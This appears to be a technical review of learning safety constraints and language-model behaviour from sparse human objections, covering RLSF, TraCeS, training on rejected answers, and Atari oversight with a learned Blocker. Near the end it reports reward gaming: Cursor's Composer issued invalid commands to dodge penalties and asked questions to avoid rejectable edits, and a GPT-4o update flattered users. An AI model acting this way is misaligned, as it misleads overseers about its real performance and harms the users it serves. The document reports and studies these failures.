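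The barrier method requires a starting policy that already meets the limit. The delivery robot's initial policy wouldn't qualify because its average cost of 1.5 per run is over the limit. The guarantee also requires a great deal of feedback. Halving the permitted gap from the best policy can require up to 256 times as many human judgements. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the barrier method never exceeded the limit, while a primal-dual method exceeded it repeatedly but came closer to the best reward.

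### What an "unsafe" label leaves open

In practice the costs are unknown, and each label carries little information about them. Suppose a supervisor marks a 500-step episode "unsafe" because of one bad step. The label provides at most one bit on average, but identifying one step out of 500 takes about nine bits. Only further episodes can show that the other 499 steps were safe.

The limit may be unknown too. Suppose the supervisor marks every street and lawn run unsafe and every other run safe. Costs of 12 for the street and 6 for the lawn then fit her labels perfectly with a limit of either 0 or 5. But the robot would never take the street with a limit of 0, and could take it on up to 42% of its runs with a limit of 5. This happens because she labels each run separately, whereas the constraint applies to the average cost over runs.

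In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) describe a general version of this ambiguity. If a learner adds the same constant to its estimated limit and to every episode's total cost, its predicted labels don't change. They tested a simple learner that estimates the costs and the limit separately. Its average cost exceeded the true limit in 7 of 12 simulated tasks, and they suspect this ambiguity was partly to blame.

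### Copying the label to every step

Chirra and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming more. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), needs to know the limit and treats every step as either safe (cost 0) or unsafe (cost 1). One unsafe step makes a whole segment unsafe, so if p(s,a) is the probability that a step is safe, then:

$$P(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$$

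Choosing the values of p that make the evaluator's labels most probable causes numerical problems on long segments, because the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. If each of 500 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is 0.7%. If an untrained network gives each step 50%, the product has 150 zeros after the decimal point. Chirra and colleagues found that training on such products makes the updates explode or vanish.

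RLSF instead copies each segment's label to all its steps and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. The best possible classifier gives each step the share of its appearances that came in safe segments:

$$p(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

If this share is below one half, RLSF sets the cost of the step to 1, and otherwise to 0. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so with enough correct labels RLSF always sets its cost to 1. A safe step gets mixed labels, so its share may fall below one half, and RLSF would then wrongly set its cost to 1.

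Suppose every delivery begins at the depot gate, and the evaluator labels whole runs. With its initial habits, the robot stands still in 10 runs out of 100 and passes the gate in the other 90. Of those 90 runs, 20 are faulty and 70 (78%) are fault-free, so RLSF classes the gate as safe. But a robot that mostly follows its task reward might take the street on 60% of its runs and the sidewalk on the rest. Only 40% of the runs through the gate would then be fault-free, and RLSF would class the gate as unsafe. Every delivery would appear to break a limit of zero, so the robot would stand still.

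Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback on every state, RLSF never underestimates a policy's true cost. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost. RLSF can still overestimate the cost. More data or shorter segments should reduce the overestimate, but it is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

Excessive caution can also sustain itself. When RLSF underestimates a state's cost, the agent visits the state and gets corrected, but when it overestimates the cost, the agent stays away and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop, together with forgetting, made policies too cautious when they kept only about the last two rounds of feedback. Raising the cost limit to offset the bias improved the reward in one task, but nobody knows the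 bias in advance, and raising the limit by more than the bias voids the safety guarantee.

### Showing only new episodes

In RLSF, the evaluator labels only the episodes that contain at least a set number of new states. A state counts as new if nothing like it has appeared in the feedback so far.

In a simulation with continuous positions and speeds, states almost never recur exactly, so RLSF groups similar states with SimHash. SimHash treats each state as an arrow from the origin, cuts the space with n random planes through the origin, and records which side of each plane the arrow points to. This gives each state an n-bit code, and states whose arrows point in similar directions tend to share a code. RLSF counts a state as new if its code has not occurred before. A larger n makes the groups finer, so more states count as new.

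The method requests labels for new episodes because the classifier is less accurate on them. As training goes on, the agent visits fewer new states, so the requests become rarer without a preset schedule. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 labelled episodes and did better than methods with a budget of 2,000 that chose episodes at random or by how unsure the classifier was about each step.

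### RLSF in simulation

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on three driving scenarios and 11 benchmark tasks, most of them from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs. They trained the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the Lagrangian penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. For comparison, they also ran PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs.

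| Task | Steps per label | Episodes shown | Reward, true cost known | Reward, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| Point Push | 1 | 6,409 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

In the Circle tasks, a robot drives around a circle without crossing two boundary lines. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot has to stay under a speed limit. In Goal and Push, a robot has to avoid obstacles while it reaches a target or moves a block to one. RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reference reward in 7 of the 11 tasks. The reference figures are from the best of several runs, while RLSF's are averages, so the table somewhat understates RLSF's relative performance.

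The results in the first three rows are impressive because each episode had only one label. In Walker2d, RLSF broke the speed limit in 0.05% of steps, compared with 0.16% for the learner that knew the true cost. In Point Circle, RLSF did worse than that learner, at 1.9% compared with 0.4%.

In the last two rows, RLSF had a label for every step, so there was no credit assignment problem to solve. Point Goal needed nearly 7.9 million labels. At one label per second, a person would need 91 days of nonstop labeling. Chirra and colleagues chose one-step segments there because the robot touches each obstacle only briefly.

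The driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic) also used one-step labels, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that an evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe. RLSF could not have learned to tell safe driving from unsafe driving if every label were the same. With one-step labels, it drove about as safely as the learner that knew the true cost and far more safely than plain PPO.

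A learned cost can also be reused to train a different robot. Chirra and colleagues took the cost learned with a simple rolling robot and used it to train a four-legged one on Circle and Goal, without new labels. The four-legged robot earned 74% as much reward on Circle and 83% as much on Goal as one trained on the true cost, and was at least as safe.

All these labels came from a script that read the simulator's true cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would be noisier, but missed violations can also bias the learned cost. If a supervisor marks only a quarter of the runs across the lawn as unsafe, the grass appears in episodes labeled safe 75% of the time. RLSF then sets its cost to 0, and more runs reinforce the error. The guarantee against underestimating cost applies when the evaluator misses nothing.

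### Splitting a label into factors

*TraCeS* (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) needs neither the limit nor a cost of 0 or 1. It assumes that once a violation makes an episode unacceptable, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable again.

A neural network multiplies together one factor for each step to get the probability that an episode is still acceptable:

$$P(\text{acceptable up to step } T) = f_1\,f_2\cdots f_T,\qquad 0\le f_t\le 1$$

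Each factor is the probability after the step divided by the probability before it. A factor near 1 means the step barely changed the probability, and a small factor means the step probably caused trouble.

For example, suppose a four-step run has factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97. Their product is 0.38, so the network thinks the supervisor would probably reject the run. Taking the negative natural logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum:

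| Step | Factor | Negative logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.030 | 3% |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.977 | 100% |

The third step carries 94% of the loss, so it gets nearly all the blame.

The network is trained only on labels for whole episodes, by making each episode's product close to 1 if the episode was accepted and close to 0 if it was rejected. An accepted run through the depot gate has a product near 1 only if the gate's factor is also near 1, so the low product of a rejected street run must come from the street. Unlike RLSF, this method gives the gate a factor near 1 even when 60% of runs are faulty, as long as the supervisor accepts some of the others. If she rejects every run that passes the gate, the network can't learn whether the gate or the street is at fault.

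This is close to the calculation that Chirra and colleagues found unstable. Low and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and don't let any logarithm fall below −7. Their network also keeps a running summary of the episode, so the same step can have a different factor depending on what came before. Low and Kumar had already used labels on whole trajectories to handle safety that depends on this history, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024). For example, if a supervisor tolerates one wheel on the grass but not three crossings in a row, the current position alone can't explain her labels.

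### Turning factors into a policy

Instead of limiting an unknown cost, TraCeS requires a certain share of episodes to be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90%. The negative logarithm of each factor serves as the cost of that step, and the limit is −log 0.9, or about 0.105:

$$E\left[\sum_t -\log f_t\right]\le -\log 0.9$$

This has the form of an ordinary CMDP, so PPO-Lagrangian can solve it.

Averaging logarithms makes the constraint stricter than the 90% rule. The four-step run above has a cost of 0.977, so a policy could produce such a run 11% of the time if its other runs had zero cost, compared with 16% under the 90% rule. The gap is wider for runs that the supervisor would almost certainly reject. A run with a cost of 7 could make up only 1.5% of episodes, compared with 10% under the original rule. If the network's probabilities are right, a policy that meets the stricter constraint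 also meets the 90% rule.

Low and colleagues warn that the factors are stand-ins and need not equal the real costs. Suppose crossing each metre of grass does the same damage, and the supervisor rejects a run once the robot has crossed more than three metres. The fourth metre would get a low factor, though crossing it did no more harm than crossing the first. In their simulations, the learned cost tended to peak around when the total crossed the limit. That helps the robot avoid rejected runs, but it doesn't make the learned cost a reliable estimate of the damage.

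### How well TraCeS learns

Low and colleagues ran experiments on 12 simulated tasks, each with a hidden limit of 25 on total cost. The table gives the reward, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | True cost and limit known | RLSF | TraCeS | Episodes labelled for TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) | 5,830 |
| Ant | 3,313 (14.4) | 2,221 (5.8) | 2,885 (19.5) | 4,657 |
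| Half Cheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,373 (22.4) | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,611 (17.1) | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) | 5,735 |
| Car Run | 578 (22.0) | – | 568 (23.3) | 8,832 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 in all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit in five, although it was given both the cost and the limit, because it tends to oscillate around the limit. However, TraCeS is meant to keep 90% of episodes acceptable, and an average cost of 24.1 in Walker2d doesn't show that it met that target. TraCeS earned 79% to 99% as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian in every task except Hopper, where it earned more.

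RLSF was given the limit of 25 but usually stayed far below it, as expected from its bias towards caution. This caution seems to have reduced its reward a lot in Ant but not in Walker2d, where RLSF beat TraCeS after using 15,227 labelled episodes. The comparison may understate RLSF's performance. Low and colleagues say they labelled episodes for both methods by whether the total cost had passed the limit, whereas RLSF is designed for labels where "unsafe" means that the segment contains an unsafe step.

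TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled episodes in each of the 12 tasks, not counting the data used to train the network before the robot started learning. Without that earlier training, TraCeS still met the limit in the four tasks where Low and colleagues tested this, but earned somewhat less reward. With only 1,000 labelled episodes, it met the limit in all 12 tasks, though its reward in Walker2d fell by a quarter.

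Each labelled episode also had more than one label, because a script recorded every 20 steps (every 5 in the shorter tasks) whether the episode was still acceptable. For a 1,000-step episode, these labels narrow the violation to one of 50 stretches and can provide up to 5.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for a single verdict. A person could give the same information by pointing to the first bad stretch, but not by giving a thumbs-down at the end.

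Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each episode, which is closer to the delivery supervisor's feedback. With 5,000 such labels, TraCeS stayed within the limit in Ant and Car Run, slightly exceeded it in Ant Run (26.6), and reached about twice the limit in Half Cheetah (50.8). Credit assignment over 1,000 steps is evidently still hard, even with thousands of labels.

Wrong labels hurt TraCeS more than Low and colleagues suggest in their summary. They call it robust when up to 10% of labels are wrong, but in Hopper its average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with only 5% wrong. In Ant Run it became more cautious instead, and its reward fell from 494 to 310 with 20% wrong.

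Low and colleagues ran only one test with human labels, and it was small. An annotator watched the Half Cheetah robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps, labelling 100 episodes for each of three training runs. After training, the robot stayed upright in 67% of test episodes with TraCeS, 50% with RLSF and 33% with the simple learner that estimates costs and limit separately. Each run had 10 test episodes, so these percentages represent 20, 15 and 10 successes out of 30. The test shows that TraCeS can learn from a person's labels, but because they switched off the task reward, it doesn't show whether TraCeS can balance those labels against a task.

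### When learned costs are too low

Methods that learn from comparisons can err in the opposite direction from RLSF. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studies learning from feedback on which of two episodes is safer and whether each is acceptable. The usual model for such data ranks episodes well but can get the size of their costs wrong. True costs often have a few extreme values, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to hit another.

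Suppose a policy's average cost per run must not exceed 3. Nine runs in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 50, so the average is 5 and the policy breaks the limit. A model that predicts 0 for the nine runs and 20 for the tenth still ranks them correctly, but its predicted average is 2, so the policy wrongly appears safe.

Li and colleagues' remedy is a *dead zone*. They fix the limit at 0, let the learned costs adjust to it, and train the model to give unacceptable episodes a cost above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. They prove that this raises the learned costs of those episodes at every stage of training. The proof doesn't show that the higher costs are closer to the truth, and too large a δ would presumably bring back excessive caution.

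### What each method must know in advance

The three methods trade assumptions about the constraint for demands on the labels.

| | RLSF | TraCeS | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Must know it | Not needed, but someone sets the acceptable share | Fixed at 0 |
| Number of constraints | Must know it, according to Low and colleagues | Not needed | One overall constraint |
| Form of cost | 0 or 1 for each step | Any, as long as a violation is permanent | Any number for each step |
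| Human input | Safe or unsafe segments | Acceptable or unacceptable so far | Acceptable or not, plus comparisons |

TraCeS needs the least information about the constraint, but it assumes that violations are permanent, so it doesn't fit a supervisor who forgives the robot for crossing the lawn once it has raked the ruts flat. It also assumes that her standards stay roughly the same throughout training. Like RLSF, it uses a Lagrangian penalty, so it can violate the constraint while it learns.

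RLSF and TraCeS both handle silence poorly when a supervisor rarely objects. If the robot records her silence as "safe" and she reports a quarter of faulty runs, RLSF gives the street a cost of 0 and the robot always takes it. TraCeS would learn that she accepts a street run 75% of the time, which gives the run a cost of 0.29. With a budget of 0.105, the robot could then take the street on 37% of its runs. If the robot knew her reporting rate, it could divide the 25% objection rate by the reporting rate and find that every street run was faulty. Neither method estimates the reporting rate, so the robot would need a model of her habits, such as SABL, before it could trust the labels.

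## Training a language model on rejected answers

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the episode ends after that one answer. The developer has a rejected answer but no better one, and some popular training methods can't use this feedback. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, needs two answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other.

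### What one rejection does

Suppose a model can give four answers to a prompt, A to D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user rejects A. The model computes a score for each answer, called a *logit*, and turns the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training lowers log p_A by moving the logits in the direction that reduces it fastest. A step of size 1 subtracts 1 − p_A from A's logit and adds p_i to every other logit i. A's logit therefore falls by 0.6, while B's rises by 0.3, C's by 0.2 and D's by 0.1.

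| Answer | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

B gains most because it was already the likeliest alternative, whether or not it is any good. If B makes the same mistake in different words, the user will soon be rejecting that instead. (A real model assigns logits to *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and writes an answer one token at a time. The arithmetic at each token is the same.)

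### Why repeated steps do damage

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so making A rarer always improves the objective, and training has no built-in stopping point. The amount subtracted from A's logit grows from 0.60 in the first step to 0.99 in the fifth. By then A has almost vanished and B has 84% of the probability, though nobody approved it. C and D gain probability at first but end up below where they started.

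Rejecting an unlikely answer can do harm in a single step. If the user rejects D instead of A, the probabilities become 0.46, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.03. The model becomes more confident in A, and C becomes less likely even though the user didn't reject it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect* and shows that it gets worse the less likely the rejected answer was. *SPS* (2026) argues that it also applies to the probabilities of whole answers.

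A thumbs-down also counts against the good parts of an answer, such as its grammatical language and any correct steps before the mistake. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) makes this point about long mathematical answers, in which right and wrong steps alternate.

### Deriving a restraint

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive an objective that can learn from rejected answers alone. They start from a *reference model* π_ref, usually the model as it was before this round of training. The ideal new model would keep the reference's answers in proportion to how likely the user is to accept them:

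$$q(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\big(1-p(\text{reject}\,|\,x,y)\big)}{1-Z}$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, and Z the share of the reference model's answers that the user rejects. To bring the new model π close to q, training maximizes the average of log π over answers drawn from q. Substituting the formula for q splits that average in two:

$$\sum_y q\log\pi = \frac{1}{1-Z}\Big[\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\log\pi \;-\; \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}\;p(\text{reject})\,\log\pi\Big]$$

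The first sum equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_ref to π, plus a constant. The second equals Z times the average of log π over rejected answers. Multiplying everything by (1 − Z)/Z doesn't change which model is best, and leaves:

$$-E_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{Z}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

The first term is the push against rejected answers from the example above. The second is the restraint, and it comes out of the algebra instead of being bolted on afterwards. (RIFT also stays near a prior policy, but measures the divergence in the opposite direction.) Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/Z with a constant β that the developer tunes. If accepted answers are available too, a weight α between 0 and 1 sets their share:

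$$\alpha\,E_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi]\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,E_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$$

In the four-answer example, a user who always rejects A rejects 40% of the reference model's answers, so the derivation gives β = 1/0.4 = 2.5. The table shows the final result of training in small steps with this and other values of β.

| β | A (rejected) | B | C | D |
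|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With the restraint at 2.5, the model stops giving A and keeps the other three answers in their old proportions. A weaker restraint favours B, and at 1 or below the model ends up giving B every time. With a stronger restraint, the model still gives A sometimes.

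This method has trouble when users rarely object. If users reject one answer in a hundred, 1/Z is 100. The derivation also treats every answer that nobody rejected as accepted. If a user dislikes A but rejects it only one time in 20, the formula lowers A's probability only from 40% to 39%. Correcting for this again requires an estimate of the user's reporting rate.

### Tests with rejections alone

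Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the reject-only version on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid stand, walk and run. For each state, the policy proposed four actions, a learned value function ranked them, and the bottom two counted as rejected. With no restraint, training could quickly collapse. They tried values of β from 0 to 2, and learning worked well only above 1.0, which is also the threshold in the four-answer example. They used 2.0 for the other reject-only tests, the value the derivation gives when half the samples are rejected.

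The clearest results come from a robot-stacking test with 140,000 recorded episodes, many of them bad. The team labelled the steps in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. A policy that imitated everything earned an average reward of 24, and one that imitated only the accepted steps earned 27. Imitating everything while pushing away from the rejected steps earned 77, and adding the accepted steps raised that to 93. The team says it built the dataset to make the effect strong. The policies that used rejections also benefited from imitating a large amount of unlabelled data that included good episodes.

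They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 500,000 prompts with four answers each. Learning from only the two worst answers to each prompt worked, again only with β above 1, but adding the best two made learning faster. All one million rejections came from a reward model trained on human preferences. The two worst answers to each prompt counted as rejected even if all four were good. The test shows that the objective is stable with plenty of negative labels, but not how well the method works with a few hundred from real users.

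### Mathematics with only the wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems by lowering the probability of wrong answers and ignoring right ones. They used the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. In each round, a model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final results.

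They measured *Pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows whether the model can still reach a right answer within 256 attempts. The table gives both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. GRPO, another standard algorithm, learns from both right and wrong answers, as PPO does here.

| Training | MATH: 1 try | MATH: 256 | AIME 2025: 1 try | AIME 2025: 256 | AMC23: 1 try | AMC23: 256 |
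|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers raised accuracy on the first try almost as much as the standard methods did. It also preserved the variety of the untrained model's answers, which training on right answers alone reduced. According to the paper's abstract, the method improves results at every number of attempts, but at 256 attempts it only ties with the untrained model on two of the three tests. On the third, AIME 2025, the score rises from 46.7% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

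Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the same arithmetic as in the four-answer example. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, that probability goes to the alternatives that were already likely. A token's logit falls in proportion to 1 − p, so if a token has a probability of 0.99, such as the obvious next word in a phrase, its logit barely falls even when the token appears in a wrong answer. Once the model stops making a mistake, the updates against that mistake stop.

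The method depends on the model already being able to produce good alternatives, and both models could. Before this training, the first model could solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 tries. The second model, Qwen3-4B, already scored 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode. Training on wrong answers with that mode switched off brought its accuracy to 94.0%, so the training seems to have brought out an existing ability more than taught a new one.

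Zhu and colleagues found that training worked better without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This need not contradict Abdolmaleki and colleagues, because other things restrained the updates. The algorithm capped how far each round could move a token's probability. Each round also used fresh answers from the current model, so the answers it penalized were mostly ones the model was likely to give, and squeezing is mildest for those. A developer who trains repeatedly on a stored log of thumbs-down marks lacks this protection. Even with both restraints, performance declined after hundreds of training steps, but giving right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones prevented the decline.

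An automatic checker graded every answer, so the feedback was neither human nor sparse. Each round produced 8,192 verdicts, and about 3,000 of them were negative at the start if the training problems were as hard as the test problems.

### Later tests and objections

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with different problems and two additional models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on wrong answers alone helped, but less than training on both right and wrong answers, and with 32 attempts it only matched that method. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the score fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model began to produce garbled text. On a version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from the DeepSeek-R1 model, performance got worse.

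Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones become common. This is the opposite of the collapse onto answer B, and both can happen. If B is acceptable, the rejections stop and the model settles on B. If the checker rejects B, C and D in turn, their probability has to move to other tokens, and most of the many thousands in the vocabulary would make no sense in the answer.

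They also tested which rejected tokens matter. Penalizing likely tokens more heavily made the model's output more varied, and penalizing unlikely ones made it less varied. In the four-answer example, entropy likewise rises slightly, from 1.28 to 1.29, when the user rejects A, and falls to 1.14 when she rejects D. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write negative examples, in the form of plausible but wrong reasoning, for other models to learn from.

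Work from 2026 mostly supports training on both right and wrong answers. *AGPO* (2026) accepts the explanation given by Zhu and colleagues but says that training only on wrong answers has limitations. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) removed the negative feedback instead. A model with half a billion parameters collapsed within 20 steps, and on a number puzzle the models trained this way gave answers with no reasoning.

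Training only on rejected answers can also fail because many standard algorithms subtract the average reward of a batch or group before learning from it. If every answer scored −1, every reward becomes zero and the model learns nothing. Zhu and colleagues had to turn this step off.

### How rarely users press the button

Deployed products get far fewer than 3,000 rejections a round. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat rated about 200 of some 36,000 responses, or 0.6%, over nine weeks. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of an AI research assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of its reports.

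Most of those ratings may be positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of the sampled ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude were positive in October 2024, and 73% in November. A product with Cider Chat's rating rate and Claude's mix of positive and negative ratings would get one thumbs-down for roughly every 650 answers.

Users also decide for themselves whether to rate an answer. *Who's in Charge?* warns that those who do, and the conversations they rate, may differ systematically from the rest. The researchers behind the scientific assistant distrusted thumbs ratings, so they measured success by clicks on links instead. At least 15% of one tool's reports received clicks, and users who clicked were more likely to come back than users who gave a thumbs-up.

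Neither study measures whether people who object want something different from people who don't, though that difference would matter most. If one user in ten dislikes bullet points and sometimes gives them a thumbs-down, while the other nine like them and never rate anything, training on rejections alone would remove bullet points for everyone.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company still considers the marks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward,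 which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. However, users are unlikely to object to being flattered, so more thumbs-down data might not have helped.

Training only on praise causes similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions and tested each version on at least a million prompts. The chatbot earned more of these reactions and became noticeably bubblier, and the most heavily trained version started ending conversations for no reason.

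The company Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a richer source of rejections. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average:

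$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Without the reward for acceptance, the average reward would be −0.25(1 − p), which is never positive, so the model would do best by suggesting nothing, like the delivery robot that stays parked.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the model had mainly stopped making ones they would have rejected. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to collect new data from each version before the next training step.

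An open imitation of this system shows why the definition of a rejection matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* records a rejection whenever the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer has only stopped to think.

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, on how users respond to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor reported these figures itself, without starting rates or margins of error.

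Composer twice learned to avoid penalties without doing the job any better. At first Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as negative examples. Later Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since users couldn't reject code it hadn't written. The rate of edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

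When an agent works unattended for a long time, people often object by interrupting it. Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Experienced users give it more freedom, but Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they also interrupt it more often during complex tasks. A model trained on interruptions would therefore learn disproportionately from experienced users and hard problems. It might also treat a new user's lack of interruptions as approval, when she had been checking each action before it ran.

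## Making a few objections go far

An agent that learns from objections receives fewer of them as it improves. If it draws an objection in a fraction p of its episodes, the next one takes 1/p episodes on average. The delivery robot's supervisor stops 5 of its first 100 runs, or about one in every 20. Once the robot makes a tenth as many faults, the supervisor stops about one run in every 200.

Suppose a person objects to 1 in 20 of a robot's runs, and each objection teaches the robot enough to lower that rate by a tenth. Reaching a rate of about 1 in 200 takes 22 objections, which take about 1,650 runs to collect. Another 22 objections lower the rate tenfold again, but collecting them takes about 16,700 more runs. At six minutes a run, someone would have to watch for 1,670 hours to provide that second set.

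### Training a stand-in for the supervisor

One way to reduce the supervisor's work is to collect her objections while the agent still performs badly, train a classifier to predict them, and then use the classifier in her place. Saunders and colleagues tested this in their Atari experiment.

Two of the researchers provided the four and a half hours of human supervision, starting with a fresh agent and a slowed-down game. Whenever they blocked an action, the agent also received a penalty. The program recorded every situation and action with the overseer's decision, and the team then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate those decisions. It scores each action and blocks any that score above a threshold. The team chose the threshold by trial to let no catastrophe through, accepting some needless blocks. This method lacks the statistical guarantee of a calibrated warning region.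 The Blocker then oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the team declared one in each of three games.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None occurred |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None occurred |
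| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The team also tested an agent that was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them once the human had left. It caused far fewer, but never stopped completely.

In Pong, the agent kept attempting the forbidden move because it forgot what it had learned. Even after mastering the game, it attempted the move about once in 100 episodes, and the probability its network gave the move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped only when the team switched off both learning and random choice. An agent that behaves well no longer sees the examples that taught it to, so a shortage of objections can make it forget old lessons as well as slow its learning of new ones. The Blocker avoids this because it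 stores the lesson in a separate network that the agent's training doesn't change. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

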